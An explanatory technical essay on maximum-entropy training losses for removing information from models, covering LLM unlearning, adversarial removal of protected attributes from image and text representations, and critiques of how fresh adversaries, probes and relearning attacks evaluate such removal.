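# Maximum-entropy objectives for removing information from models in unlearning, fairness and privacy

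## Training toward an uninformative output, and what counts as removal

A classifier or a language model turns an input into a probability distribution over possible outcomes, such as ten kinds of object or the 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) that could come next in a text. Entropy measures how uncertain the distribution is, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A maximum-entropy objective is a training loss that pushes a chosen prediction toward this uniform distribution, so that someone who sees the prediction learns nothing from it. Researchers in machine unlearning, fairness and privacy all use such losses, but to remove different kinds of information.

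Unlearning tries to remove the influence of a forget set of examples from a trained model while keeping its performance on a retain set. With language models, the target is often a fact, an author or a body of hazardous knowledge, which is less precisely defined than a list of examples. Fairness researchers try to prevent a model's representation (the vector of internal activations it computes from an input) from revealing a protected attribute, such as gender. In privacy work, the information to hide may be just the fact that someone's record was in the training data. Membership inference attacks try to determine this from the model's behaviour.

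Some of the motive for unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that machine-learning researchers often take this to cover trained models too, though that reading is still debated. They distinguish two goals now called "unlearning": removing the effect of training data from a model, and keeping certain content out of its outputs. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by the same distinction in intent in *SoK*. They suggest that complying with a deletion law may require the first, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only the second.

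### Why a uniform prediction looks like the goal

A model with no information about a question can only guess, and the uniform distribution is the guess that favours no answer. *Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten* (2025), which deals with models that several parties train jointly, states without qualification that "true forgetting requires maximum uncertainty in predictions".

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more careful argument. Successful removal is usually judged against a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. For a large language model, that retraining is too expensive, and the retrained model's outputs can't be predicted. Yuan, Pang and colleagues built a small stand-in, which made up answers to questions about people it had never encountered. GPT-4o classified 74% of its answers as hallucinations.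 An unlearned model that copied this behaviour would produce plausible falsehoods about the people who had asked to be forgotten. They therefore chose a reference that anyone can define, a randomly initialised network. It has no knowledge of the forget set, and they treat its prediction for each next token as uniform.

A network retrained without the forget set still has what it learned from the other data, so its outputs on that set can be much more informative than an untrained network's. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), image classifiers retrained without a set of weakly memorised examples still labelled 73.6% of those examples correctly, presumably because they had learned the same classes from other pictures. Unlearning with random labels lowered the figure to 36.2%, which is much further from the retrained model's accuracy than the 82.9% that plain fine-tuning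 achieved. Language models show a cruder version of the same gap. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trains predictions toward uniform and reports that the responses it counts as forgotten are almost always gibberish, which a model that had merely missed a few documents would not produce. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classifies entropy losses as "obfuscation" and proposes reserving the term "machine unlearning" for methods whose result is close to indistinguishable from retraining.

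One fix is to change the target, and *PURGE* (2026) offers the original model's average prediction over the retain set as an alternative to the uniform distribution. With ten balanced classes and one of them removed, an accurate classifier's average is roughly 1/9 for each remaining class and almost zero for the forgotten one. The claim that this makes outputs statistically indistinguishable from a retrained model's seems too strong, because the target is the same for every forgotten image, while a classifier trained without trucks would probably label a truck as a car more often than as a frog.

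A similar mismatch arises in fairness and privacy. If 70% of the people in a dataset are women, a predictor with no information about an individual should assign a probability of 0.70 to that person being a woman. This prediction has an entropy of 0.61 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), while the maximum, 0.69 nats, occurs at a probability of 0.50. In privacy, if a model gives confident predictions on ordinary unseen examples but flat ones on the records it was trained to hide, the flat predictions reveal which records those are.

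### Two losses with the same minimum

For K outcomes with probabilities p_1, …, p_K, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i.

It runs from 0, when one outcome has all the probability, to log K at the uniform distribution U, where every outcome has probability 1/K. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i),

measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero only when the two coincide, and it is not symmetric. There are therefore two ways to measure the distance between a prediction and U. The first is

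KL(p ‖ U) = Σ p_i log(K p_i) = log K − H(p),

so minimising it is the same thing as maximising entropy. This is the loss that Yuan and colleagues apply to each next token. The second is

KL(U ‖ p) = −log K − (1/K) Σ log p_i.

Its last term, including the minus sign, is the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform label over all K outcomes, so this loss equals the ordinary training loss on uniform labels, up to the constant log K. Training on labels drawn uniformly at random has the same expected loss, so random-label unlearning is a noisy version of this method. Both directions predate their use in unlearning. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) used them to discourage overconfidence in ordinary training, calling the first a "confidence penalty" and the second "label smoothing".

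The losses agree about where training should end and disagree about how to get there. A network computes a score, or logit, z_i for each outcome, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). Differentiating KL(p ‖ U) through the softmax gives p_i log p_i − p_i Σ p_j log p_j, and since the sum is −H(p), the gradient on logit i is

p_i (log p_i + H(p)).

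For KL(U ‖ p) the gradient is simply

p_i − 1/K.

With four outcomes and a confident prediction, the difference is large:

| Prediction p | KL(p ‖ U) | its gradient on the top logit | KL(U ‖ p) | its gradient on the top logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.22 | 0.13 | 2.08 | 0.72 |
| (0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 1.38 | 0.003 | 5.52 | 0.75 |

As the prediction approaches certainty, KL(p ‖ U) levels off at its maximum of log 4 ≈ 1.39, so its slope is almost zero, whereas KL(U ‖ p) has no maximum. *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) attributes the levelling off to how KL(p ‖ U) weights the error on each outcome by the probability the model already gives it, so the outcomes whose probabilities most need raising count least.

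This matters because models predict memorised examples with near-certainty. How much it matters depends on the optimiser. Adam, the common choice, rescales gradients, so a tiny gradient can still produce a step of normal size when the forgetting loss acts alone. But methods nearly always add a loss on the retain set, and the gradient of 0.003 then competes with the gradient of that loss. An advantage of the ceiling is that it keeps the loss from growing without limit. Both uniform-target losses are also lowest when the output is uniform, whereas gradient ascent, the older method of maximising the error on the forget set, has no such stopping point.

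### Four predictions to flatten

Either loss is applied to a prediction. The simplest choice is the model's own output on the forget set, as in *PURGE* or in the next-token loss of Yuan and colleagues. Fairness researchers more often flatten the output of a training adversary, a second classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from the representation, so that the loss changes the representation itself.

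A designer can also maximize entropy at intermediate layers. The model's readout, which turns a representation into a prediction, normally receives only the last layer's activations, but the designer can feed it an earlier layer's activations and train the resulting predictions toward a uniform distribution. Another option, which takes more computation, is to simulate a few steps of the fine-tuning that an attacker might do. The designer computes the entropy of the predictions after those steps and adjusts the starting weights so that the entropy stays high.

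In every case the gradient disappears once the chosen prediction is flat, whatever the rest of the network still contains.

### A hidden coordinate that survives

A very small model with one hidden coordinate h is enough to show this. The coordinate is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. The four output tokens have readout weights (3, −3, 0, 0), and each token's logit is its weight times h. The first token is correct when h = +1, and the second is correct when h = −1. When h = +1, the logits are (3, −3, 0, 0), the softmax gives the correct token a probability of 0.91, and the entropy is 0.38 nats.

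If all four weights are set to zero, every logit is zero, every token has probability 0.25, and the entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. Both uniform-target losses are then zero, so training can't lower them further. Yet h is still +1 or −1, and a probe (a new classifier trained on the frozen model's representations) predicts it without error.

Mutual information expresses the same result as a number. For two quantities A and B,

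I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B),

the amount by which seeing B reduces the uncertainty about A. Let S be the sign that the model should forget. Between S and the hidden coordinate the mutual information is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, all there is to know, both before and after the edit. Between S and a token sampled from the output it falls from 0.61 nats to zero. The output depends on S only through the representation, so it can never carry more information about S than the representation does, but it can easily carry less. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a version of this separation for language models.

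Training could in principle have removed h instead of setting the readout weights to zero. The gradient on h is the sum of the logit gradients, each multiplied by its readout weight. For h = +1 under KL(U ‖ p), it starts at about 2.7, which pushes h toward zero. This gradient vanishes once the readout weights are zero, so if both layers can change, the result depends on whether h or the weights reach zero first.

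A nearly uniform output can still reveal the right answer. With weights of (0.04, −0.04, 0, 0), the entropy is within 0.001 nats of its maximum, but the right token has probability 0.26 and the others 0.25 or less, so a user who always picks the most likely token will be right.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built essentially a trained version of this toy model, an autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers. They trained it to suppress the output for one feature by penalizing the output's size, not its entropy, so the experiment tells us more about readouts in general than about this loss. Their score was the chance that an input containing the feature ranks above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Training with the encoder held fixed lowered the score to 0.505. Restoring a single saved number, the output's bias, raised it to 0.815 on average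 across 100 models. In another comparison, dividing the feature's readout by 17 left the score unchanged, which is another instance of the near-uniform problem.

As Samanta and colleagues note, the fixed encoder guarantees that the signal survives. When they let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, restoring the bias had no effect (0.501), and a linear probe's score on the hidden activations fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible probes could still detect traces. So an output loss can weaken a representation when the gradient reaches it, but the final output alone is not enough to tell whether it has. *WSS-CL* (2025), a method for image classifiers, treats a uniform output as "effectively erasing any mapping" between the forget set and the classes, but the toy model with the fixed encoder meets that description and still retains the signal.

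### Suppression, erasure and three tests

Suppression hides information from the prediction but leaves it in the representation or the weights. Erasure means that nobody can recover the information from outputs, representations or weights any better than from a model that never had it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) formalize the condition on the weights as I(θ_u; Y) = 0, where θ_u is the weights after unlearning and Y is the answer to a question. In their example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and the unlearned weights should not be predictably different if the true year had been 1949. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

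The comparison with a model that never had the information matters here because such a model is rarely blank. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they apply it to retraining, because a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce something that resembles Spiderman. Retraining removes the listed data but not what the remaining data imply.

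Three kinds of test check for information that an output loss may have left in the model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) groups probing with other attacks on hidden layers and treats relearning as a separate test.

Probing trains a new classifier or decoder on the frozen representations. Reisizadeh and colleagues train their probe on 80% of the forget set and score it on the other 20%, so that it can't succeed by memorising the answers. Even on held-out data, a probe may succeed because any competent model computes the feature it detects, in which case its success is not evidence that the model retains information from the forget set.

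In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a method closely related to probing. They took image classifiers that had unlearned one class, copied class-specific features from the original model back into a middle layer, and checked whether the later layers recognised the class again. For birds, this raised accuracy from 0% to 100% after random-label unlearning, but it also raised the retrained control from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. On a second dataset, the control was easier to restore than the random-label model at two of the three layers. They conclude that features from pretraining survive retraining, which is plausible because the control restarted from a checkpoint pretrained on a huge image collection. The procedure may also supply part of the signal it detects, because it inserts the original model's features at ten times the measured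 difference. Under either explanation, the 100% result does not show what random-label training left in place.

A relearning attack fine-tunes the unlearned model briefly and checks whether the removed knowledge returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless data should ideally not bring the target knowledge back in a retrained model, whereas unlearned models tend to recover it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned on the forget set itself and found that a retrained model resisted relearning best, while models unlearned by gradient ascent or by training on "I don't know" answers recovered quickly. The retrained model is an essential control because fine-tuning on the forget set can teach it to any model. Deeb and Roger make this objection to relearning tests in general, since no particular number of fine-tuning steps separates reviving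 old knowledge from learning it afresh.

Even fine-tuning on other material can teach a model to answer the test questions. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, and its accuracy rose on questions about the others. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had no memory of these authors to recover. The improvement came from regularities in the benchmark that carry over from one author to another.

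Deeb and Roger try to avoid this problem by fine-tuning on some of the removed facts and testing on others that the first group doesn't help the model guess. For facts from pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, none of which used an entropy loss. The ratio isn't corrected for lucky guesses, so a model that retained none of the facts would still score well above zero, but 88% is hard to explain by guessing alone.

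An extraction attack tries to recover the information by querying the model or reading its activations, without changing the weights. Some success is normal here too. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that the clean model for TOFU, trained without the forget set, often gave correct answers about authors who were not in its training data. Yuan and colleagues measured a word overlap of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1, between such a model's answers and the true ones. An unlearned model may therefore have nothing left to extract even if it scores 0.41, and a score of zero would be unlike that of any clean model.

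Optimised prompts bring a further complication because a long enough prompt can itself contain the answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token adversarial prefix holds about 1,500 bits, and that encoding the correct answers obtained by one published attack would take about 1,430 bits. To test this, they overfitted a copy of a small Llama model to the exam questions, optimised a prefix on that copy, and then placed the prefix before the same questions for the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had not undergone unlearning.

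All three tests need a score from a clean model under the same attack. For a protected attribute, the equivalent is the score from guessing with base rates alone, and for membership it is the model's behaviour on similar records that it never trained on. For language models, where retraining is impractical, researchers build a substitute. *FIT to Forget* (2026) follows the common recipe of writing synthetic data, checking that the base model scores low on it, and fine-tuning one copy on all of it and another on only the retain portion. The second copy serves as the retrained model. The recipe's weakness is that the knowledge to be removed comes from a short round of fine-tuning rather than from pretraining. Deeb and Roger compared the two and found signs that tests on fine-tuned facts make unlearning look more robust than it is.

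## Removing protected attributes from image features

A face-recognition system stores a vector of features for each person it enrols. The vector only has to identify the person, but it may also reveal their age or gender. The designer can train the encoder, the network that turns an image into this vector, to leave such attributes out. Unlearning, by contrast, starts from a model that already holds the unwanted information.

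### Lowering the likelihood of the true label

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained an encoder together with a training adversary that predicts a two-valued attribute S from the representation Z. Their loss has three parts,

L = α C + β D + γ E,

where C is the error in reconstructing the input from Z, E is the error on the task, and D is the average log-probability that the adversary gives to the true value of S. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to raise D and the encoder's weights to lower L. Without C and E, an encoder that produced the same vector for everybody would be a perfect solution.

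The two networks are hard to balance. Edwards and Storkey note that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above 90% and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. In one experiment, they overlaid text on photographs of faces and trained a network to remove it without showing it the same photograph with and without text. The results looked plausible at normal size but not when magnified.

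One study measures fairness as the gap between two groups in the share of favourable decisions, using census and hospital records. It proves that this gap can't exceed the largest difference that any adversary in a given class could find between the groups' representations. The proof doesn't cover a training adversary weaker than the best one in that class, so a proper test needs a new adversary, a probe trained after the encoder is finished.

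*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) extended the game to attributes with more than two values, such as the direction of the light on a face. Its encoder takes the attribute as an extra input, so it needs the label to compute a representation even after training.

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, argue against removing an attribute by lowering the adversary's likelihood for the true label. Suppose an attribute has three values, the first is correct, and the adversary predicts either (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) or (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The likelihood loss is the same for both because the correct value has the same probability. But the first prediction favours the third value, and its entropy is 1.01 nats, compared with 1.10 for the uniform prediction. With two values and a fixed adversary, the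 likelihood is also lowest when the adversary confidently predicts the wrong value, so a new adversary can recover the attribute by learning to reverse the prediction.

The example is a weaker objection than it appears because it concerns a single image. If the adversary's probabilities are accurate, 33% of all images that receive the first prediction have the first value, 17% the second and 50% the third. The log-likelihood averaged over these images is −1.01, against −1.10 for the uniform prediction, so the average loss distinguishes the two cases. Xie and colleagues had already shown that, with an optimal adversary, their likelihood game maximises the entropy of S given the representation. The objection still applies when the adversary lags behind the encoder.

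### Three networks and their losses

Roy and Boddeti's method, MaxEnt-ARL (maximum entropy adversarial representation learning), trains an encoder, a task predictor and a training adversary, which they call the discriminator. Let q_T(t|z) be the task predictor's distribution over task labels, q_D(s|z) the adversary's distribution over the K values of the attribute, and p the distribution of the true labels. The three losses are

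V_1 = KL(p(s|x) ‖ q_D(s|z)),

V_2 = KL(p(t|x) ‖ q_T(t|z)),

V_3 = KL(q_D(s|z) ‖ U).

The adversary minimises V_1, while the encoder and the task predictor minimise V_2 + α V_3. When each image has one true label, V_1 and V_2 are ordinary classification losses. V_3 equals log K − H(q_D), and its gradient shrinks as a prediction approaches certainty. The gradient of the likelihood loss shrinks faster: when an adversary with four outcomes gives the true one a probability of 0.9997, the gradient on the top logit is 0.0003 for the likelihood loss and 0.003 for V_3.

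V_3 also doesn't contain the true attribute, so the encoder can learn from images whose attribute label is missing or withheld by the designer, although the adversary still needs labelled images.

### Why the optimum is the base rate

For a fixed encoder, Roy and Boddeti prove that the best adversary predicts p(s|z), the true frequency of each attribute value among images with representation z. They claim that if the attribute and the task are independent, the optimal encoder makes this prediction uniform. Their proof requires only that the adversary's probabilities sum to one. It omits the constraint that p(s|z), averaged over all images, must equal p(s), the attribute's frequency in the population, which no encoder can change.

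With an optimal adversary, the average of V_3 is

log K − H(S | Z) = [log K − H(S)] + I(S; Z).

The bracketed term is constant, so minimising the loss maximises H(S | Z) and minimises the mutual information. The minimum, I(S; Z) = 0, is reached when p(s|z) = p(s) for every z. If 67% of the people are men, the predicted probabilities are then 0.67 for men and 0.33 for women, and their entropy is 0.634 nats, below the 0.693 nats possible with a balanced attribute.

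An encoder could still make the adversary's prediction uniform for some people by giving one vector to all the women and an equal number of men, and a second vector to the remaining 34% of the population, all men. The adversary would then predict 50–50 for the first group and be certain about the second. The average entropy would be 0.66 × 0.693 = 0.457 nats, and the representation would reveal 0.18 nats about gender, whereas one independent of gender would reveal none.

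The mistake doesn't invalidate the method, because the loss is still lowest when Z is independent of S. But it changes the baseline for testing a fresh adversary, which is 67% accuracy rather than 50% when the data is 67% men. A designer could also replace U in V_3 with the base rates, which would make the average loss exactly I(S; Z), with a minimum of zero.

Independence of the attribute and the task is a strong assumption. Xie and colleagues call the independent case a "win-win equilibrium", since removing the lighting direction from the representation of a face doesn't make the person harder to identify. When the two are correlated, removing the attribute conflicts with predicting the task label. If the representation Z determines the task label T, then its mutual information with the attribute S, I(S; Z), is at least I(S; T), because anyone can compute T from Z and use it to predict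 S.

Suppose that 30% of the men and 10% of the women have a high income, again with 67% men. A representation that predicts income perfectly must reveal at least 0.03 nats about gender. The probability of being a man is 0.86 for someone with a high income and 0.61 for someone with a low one. The best guess is "man" in both cases, so an adversary that predicts gender from income is right exactly 67% of the time, the same as without any information about income. The adversary's accuracy alone can therefore miss a leak. The weight α sets how much task accuracy to give up to reduce the leak.

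### Circling and converging

The likelihood and entropy games have the same optimum when the adversary is optimal, so any advantage of one over the other has to come from training. Roy and Boddeti compare them in a game with three scalar weights. The encoder multiplies its input by w_1, and the adversary and task predictor multiply the encoder's output by w_2 and w_3, respectively. The input is always 1, and it appears once with each of the four combinations of two binary labels. With w_3 at zero, the weights in the entropy game converge to the point where all three are zero, while those in the likelihood game rotate around it without reaching it.

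Expanding both objectives for small a = w_1 w_2 explains the difference, assuming the usual sigmoid outputs. The adversary's loss is then about log 2 + a²/8, and V_3 is about a²/8. The adversary shrinks w_2 in both games. In the likelihood game, the encoder increases the adversary's loss by growing w_1 at the rate that keeps w_1² + w_2² constant, so the weights move along a circle. In the entropy game, the encoder shrinks w_1 too.

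This is evidence about training stability, not removal, because the input is identical for every label and the representation therefore has no information about the attribute. By the same approximation, the circular path also ends where w_2 = 0, and the adversary's prediction there is already 50–50. Both games converged when Roy and Boddeti gave the adversary a squared term.

Another experiment used a small network on points from four Gaussian clusters, with shape as the task and colour as the protected attribute. A newly trained adversary recovered the colour 63% of the time after entropy training and 70% after likelihood training. If the two colours are equally common, chance is 50%, so both representations still contained information about colour.

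### What fresh adversaries recovered

The larger tests use real data. German credit covers 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit, and Adult covers 45,222 people with incomes above or below $50,000. Extended Yale B has photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The majority rates below follow from a table in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019). For CIFAR, the table shows points where the two methods have almost the same task accuracy.

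| Data and attribute | Likelihood game: task / attribute (%) | MaxEnt-ARL: task / attribute (%) | Attribute score without a leak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, gender or age | 74.4 / 80.2 | 86.3 / 72.7 | 81.0 (majority, for age) |
| Adult, gender | 84.4 / 67.7 | 84.6 / 65.5 | 67.4 (majority) |
| Extended Yale B, lighting | 89 / 57 | 89 / 40 | 20 (chance) |
| CIFAR-10, exact class | 97.5 / 20.8 | 97.5 / 21.2 | 19.4 (from the task answer) |
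| CIFAR-100, exact class | 70.5 / 15.1 | 70.5 / 16.4 | 14.1 (from the task answer) |

The German result is the least reliable in the table, although it looks like the best. Sadeghi and colleagues, who share an author with the original paper, report 72.5% on the task and 80.0% on the attribute for the same method. They identify the attribute as age, while Roy and Boddeti identify it as gender, and the two scores for the raw data, 87% and 80%, are swapped between the papers. By the later figures, MaxEnt-ARL does about as well as the other methods, and no method's adversary beats the majority rate. If the 72.7% is for gender, 81.0% is the wrong rate to compare it with.

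On Adult, the fresh adversary scored 65.5%, which is 1.9 points worse than always guessing the more common gender, probably because it overfit its training data. The likelihood game's 67.7% is also about the majority rate, so the difference between the two scores is little evidence that either method removes more gender information. Both methods removed a substantial amount, since an adversary on the raw data scored 85.0%, but accuracy at the majority rate doesn't rule out the kind of leak in the income example.

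Extended Yale B is the clearest case because lighting and identity are independent, so removing all information about lighting should not make identity harder to recognise. On the raw images, a classifier recognised the lighting 96% of the time and the person 78% of the time. MaxEnt-ARL lowered lighting accuracy to 40%, which is still twice the chance rate, and raised identity accuracy to 89%.

Part of the gap between 57% and 40% may be due to the test classifier. Roy and Boddeti took the likelihood game's 57% from the earlier paper but got the 40% with an adversary they trained themselves. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) tested a single representation of these faces with two classifiers. Logistic regression recovered the lighting 56.5% of the time and a random forest 43.5%.

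Sadeghi and colleagues reduced the accuracy of predicting lighting to 20%, with identity accuracy at 86%. They restricted the training adversary and the task predictor to linear regression, which let them compute the optimal encoder directly, without having to update an adversary as the encoder changed. They then tested the encoder with a two-layer network, which is stronger than the linear adversary used in the optimisation. The remaining 20 points of lighting accuracy in MaxEnt-ARL are therefore due to a shortcoming of the training, not a limit set by the data. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018), Moyer, Gao and colleagues had already argued that adversaries are unnecessary for this purpose and sometimes counter-productive.

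The CIFAR tests differ because the attribute determines the task label. In CIFAR-10, the task is to tell living things from objects, and the attribute is the exact class. No representation can achieve the ideal Roy and Boddeti describe, which is 100% accuracy on the task and 10% for the adversary. Six classes are living and four are not, so an adversary that knows the task label can guess one class from the correct group and be right 20% of the time. In CIFAR-100, the task is to identify which of 20 superclasses an image belongs to. Each superclass has five classes, so the same strategy also gives 20%. The last column of the table shows the lower figure for an imperfect task predictor.

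By this measure, an unprotected encoder leaked little on CIFAR-10, with 97.8% accuracy on the task and 23.4% for the adversary. It leaked more on CIFAR-100, where the figures were 72.0% and 30.7%. Both games cut the adversary's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about half, with almost no loss of task accuracy. At equal task accuracy, the likelihood game leaked slightly less on both datasets.

Roy and Boddeti nevertheless conclude that MaxEnt-ARL does better, because they compare whole trade-off curves, keeping the best points from five repetitions. The advantage comes from stronger settings of α. On CIFAR-100, MaxEnt-ARL reached 59.1% task accuracy while its adversary reached 2.8%. The likelihood game's task accuracy fell straight from 69.4% to 24.7%, and its adversary still reached 6.8% at that lower point.

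The adversary's 2.8% accuracy is misleadingly low. With a task accuracy of 59.1%, an adversary could run the task predictor on the representation, guess one class from the predicted superclass, and be right at least 11.8% of the time. The fresh adversary had the same number of layers and the same input vector as the task predictor, yet it missed most of this information. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, at a task accuracy of 92.3%, the adversary scored 12.0% when at least 18% was achievable. Its predictions had an average entropy of 2.27 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30, but the task accuracy alone implies that the true uncertainty about the class, H(S | Z), is at most 1.90 nats. In this part of the curve, the representation still contains information about the class that this particular adversary failed to extract.

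### Focal entropy

*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) describes how information can leak despite the entropy loss. Entropy depends on the list of probabilities but not on which class each belongs to, so it doesn't change if an encoder makes person A look like person B and B look like A. Such a one-to-one swap preserves all the information, and a newly trained adversary can learn to undo it.

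Confidently swapping two people's labels can't be the whole explanation, because a confident prediction has zero entropy and the loss penalises it equally whether it is right or wrong. A better explanation is a nearly flat prediction whose small peak always falls on B for person A, since the peak still identifies A. Klein and Nabi report that ordinary entropy training on CIFAR-100 made accuracy oscillate repeatedly, which they attribute to shortcuts of this sort.

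Their remedy is to concentrate on the confusions that are hardest to fake. For each image they select the n classes most similar to it, out of K, using either labels or the scores of a classifier. The aim is to spread probability evenly among the similar classes and evenly among the others. The target distribution τ that they print is

τ = (K − n) / (nK) for each similar class,

τ = n / ((K − n)K) for each of the others,

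and the loss is KL(q_D ‖ τ) in place of KL(q_D ‖ U). They describe τ as dividing the probability equally between the two groups, which the formula doesn't do. With K = 100 and n = 5, each similar class gets 0.19 and the group gets 95% of the total. An equal division would give each similar class 0.10.

In training they use a simpler version, which adds up the distance from uniform within each group,

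KL(q_similar ‖ U_similar) + KL(q_other ‖ U_other).

If the probabilities in each group are rescaled to sum to one, this loss does not constrain how the total probability is divided between the groups. The ordinary uniform distribution is then one of its minima, so the grouping changes how strongly the loss weights confusion among similar classes during training.

The design also differs from MaxEnt-ARL in splitting the encoder's output into two halves, one for the task and one for the protected attribute, each with its own predictor and adversary. The user discards the second half after training. Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020) had earlier combined entropy maximisation with a similar division in *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, and required the two parts to be orthogonal.

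On CIFAR-100, focal entropy reached 82% accuracy on the task, and a fresh adversary reached 16%. Ordinary entropy in the same architecture gave 70% and 16%. An adversary that used only the answer to the task would score one fifth of the task accuracy, which is 16.4% for focal entropy and 14% for ordinary entropy. The adversary therefore found no further leak with focal entropy, but scored two points above this limit with ordinary entropy. In Klein and Nabi's table, the method of Sarhan and colleagues (71% and 14%) and a nonlinear version of the closed-form method (80% and 16%) are also at the limit. Some other entries in the table are doubtful, such as an adversary score of 80% for the likelihood game, where Roy and Boddeti had measured about 15%.

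The 12-point gain on the task may come from the choice of n. Klein and Nabi set n = 5 for CIFAR-100, where each superclass has five classes. If the five similar classes mostly belong to one superclass, the loss trains the encoder to blur the distinctions within the superclass but lets it keep the superclass itself, which is what the task predicts. Ordinary entropy discourages the encoder from keeping either. The choice suits this benchmark, but it would leave the group exposed in cases where the group is also private, such as a person's ethnicity.

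For German credit, Adult and Extended Yale B, Klein and Nabi set n to the total number of classes, which reduces focal entropy to ordinary entropy. Their results on these datasets are therefore evidence about the divided encoder rather than the new loss. On Extended Yale B, they report 90% accuracy for identity and 20% for lighting, which is chance. A maximum-entropy loss can therefore reduce lighting prediction to chance, at least for their adversary, whereas MaxEnt-ARL had only reduced it to 40%. On Adult, their adversary's accuracy was 62%, five points below the rate from always guessing the majority class, so the adversary was probably weak.

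Klein and Nabi's hardest test uses CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. The task is to predict 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses, while keeping the person's identity private. Without an adversarial loss, a newly trained adversary identified the right person 75.1% of the time. Ordinary entropy lowered this to 6.1%, and focal entropy with n = 16 lowered it to 0.7%, with task accuracy at 90% in both cases. Klein and Nabi also mapped which identity the adversary chose for each person, and found that with focal entropy it assigned many people to the same few identities. A newly trained adversary can't reverse this many-to-one confusion.

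They also repeated the attack with a classifier of about twice the capacity, which recovered 0.9%. The 0.01% expected from uniform guessing isn't a fair baseline, because 40 attributes of a face narrow down who it is.

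## Removing author demographics from text features

A text classifier can pick up an author's race, gender or age while learning an unrelated task, because word choice varies with all three. Elazar and Goldberg (*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, 2018) tested whether adversarial training removes this information, and checked the result with a newly trained adversary.

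Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets. In DIAL, each tweet is labeled as African-American or Standard American English, which serves as a proxy for the author's race. The labels are based partly on the tweets' words, so race is unusually easy to predict from these texts. PAN16 has tweets by 436 people of known gender and age group (18–34, or 35 and over). Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and mentions from the tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. They also balanced the data so that guessing the attribute gives 50% accuracy, even when the task label is known.

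The encoder is an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word and ends with one vector. If L_task is the task error and L_adv is the training adversary's cross-entropy on the true attribute, the adversary minimises L_adv while the encoder minimises

L_task − λ L_adv.

A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary allows both to be trained at once. It leaves the vector unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, which pushes the encoder to increase the adversary's loss.

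The training adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new adversary with the same architecture on the same tweets.

| Attribute (task) | Training adversary (%) | Fresh adversary (%) | Fresh adversary on an encoder trained without one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (sentiment) | 51.0 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| Race (mentions) | 53.9 | 63.1 | 71.5 |
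| Gender (mentions) | 50.5 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| Age (mentions) | 50.4 | 57.3 | 59.4 |

(An adversary that is right 49% of the time counts as 51%, since reversing its guesses gives 51%.)

Adversarial training removed 59% of the race signal from the sentiment encoder but only 16% of the gender signal, with signal measured as prediction accuracy above 50%. Gender could still be predicted from a single tweet with 58.5% accuracy. If errors on different tweets were independent, a majority vote over 100 tweets would identify an author's gender about 96% of the time. The real figure would be lower because one author's tweets resemble each other.

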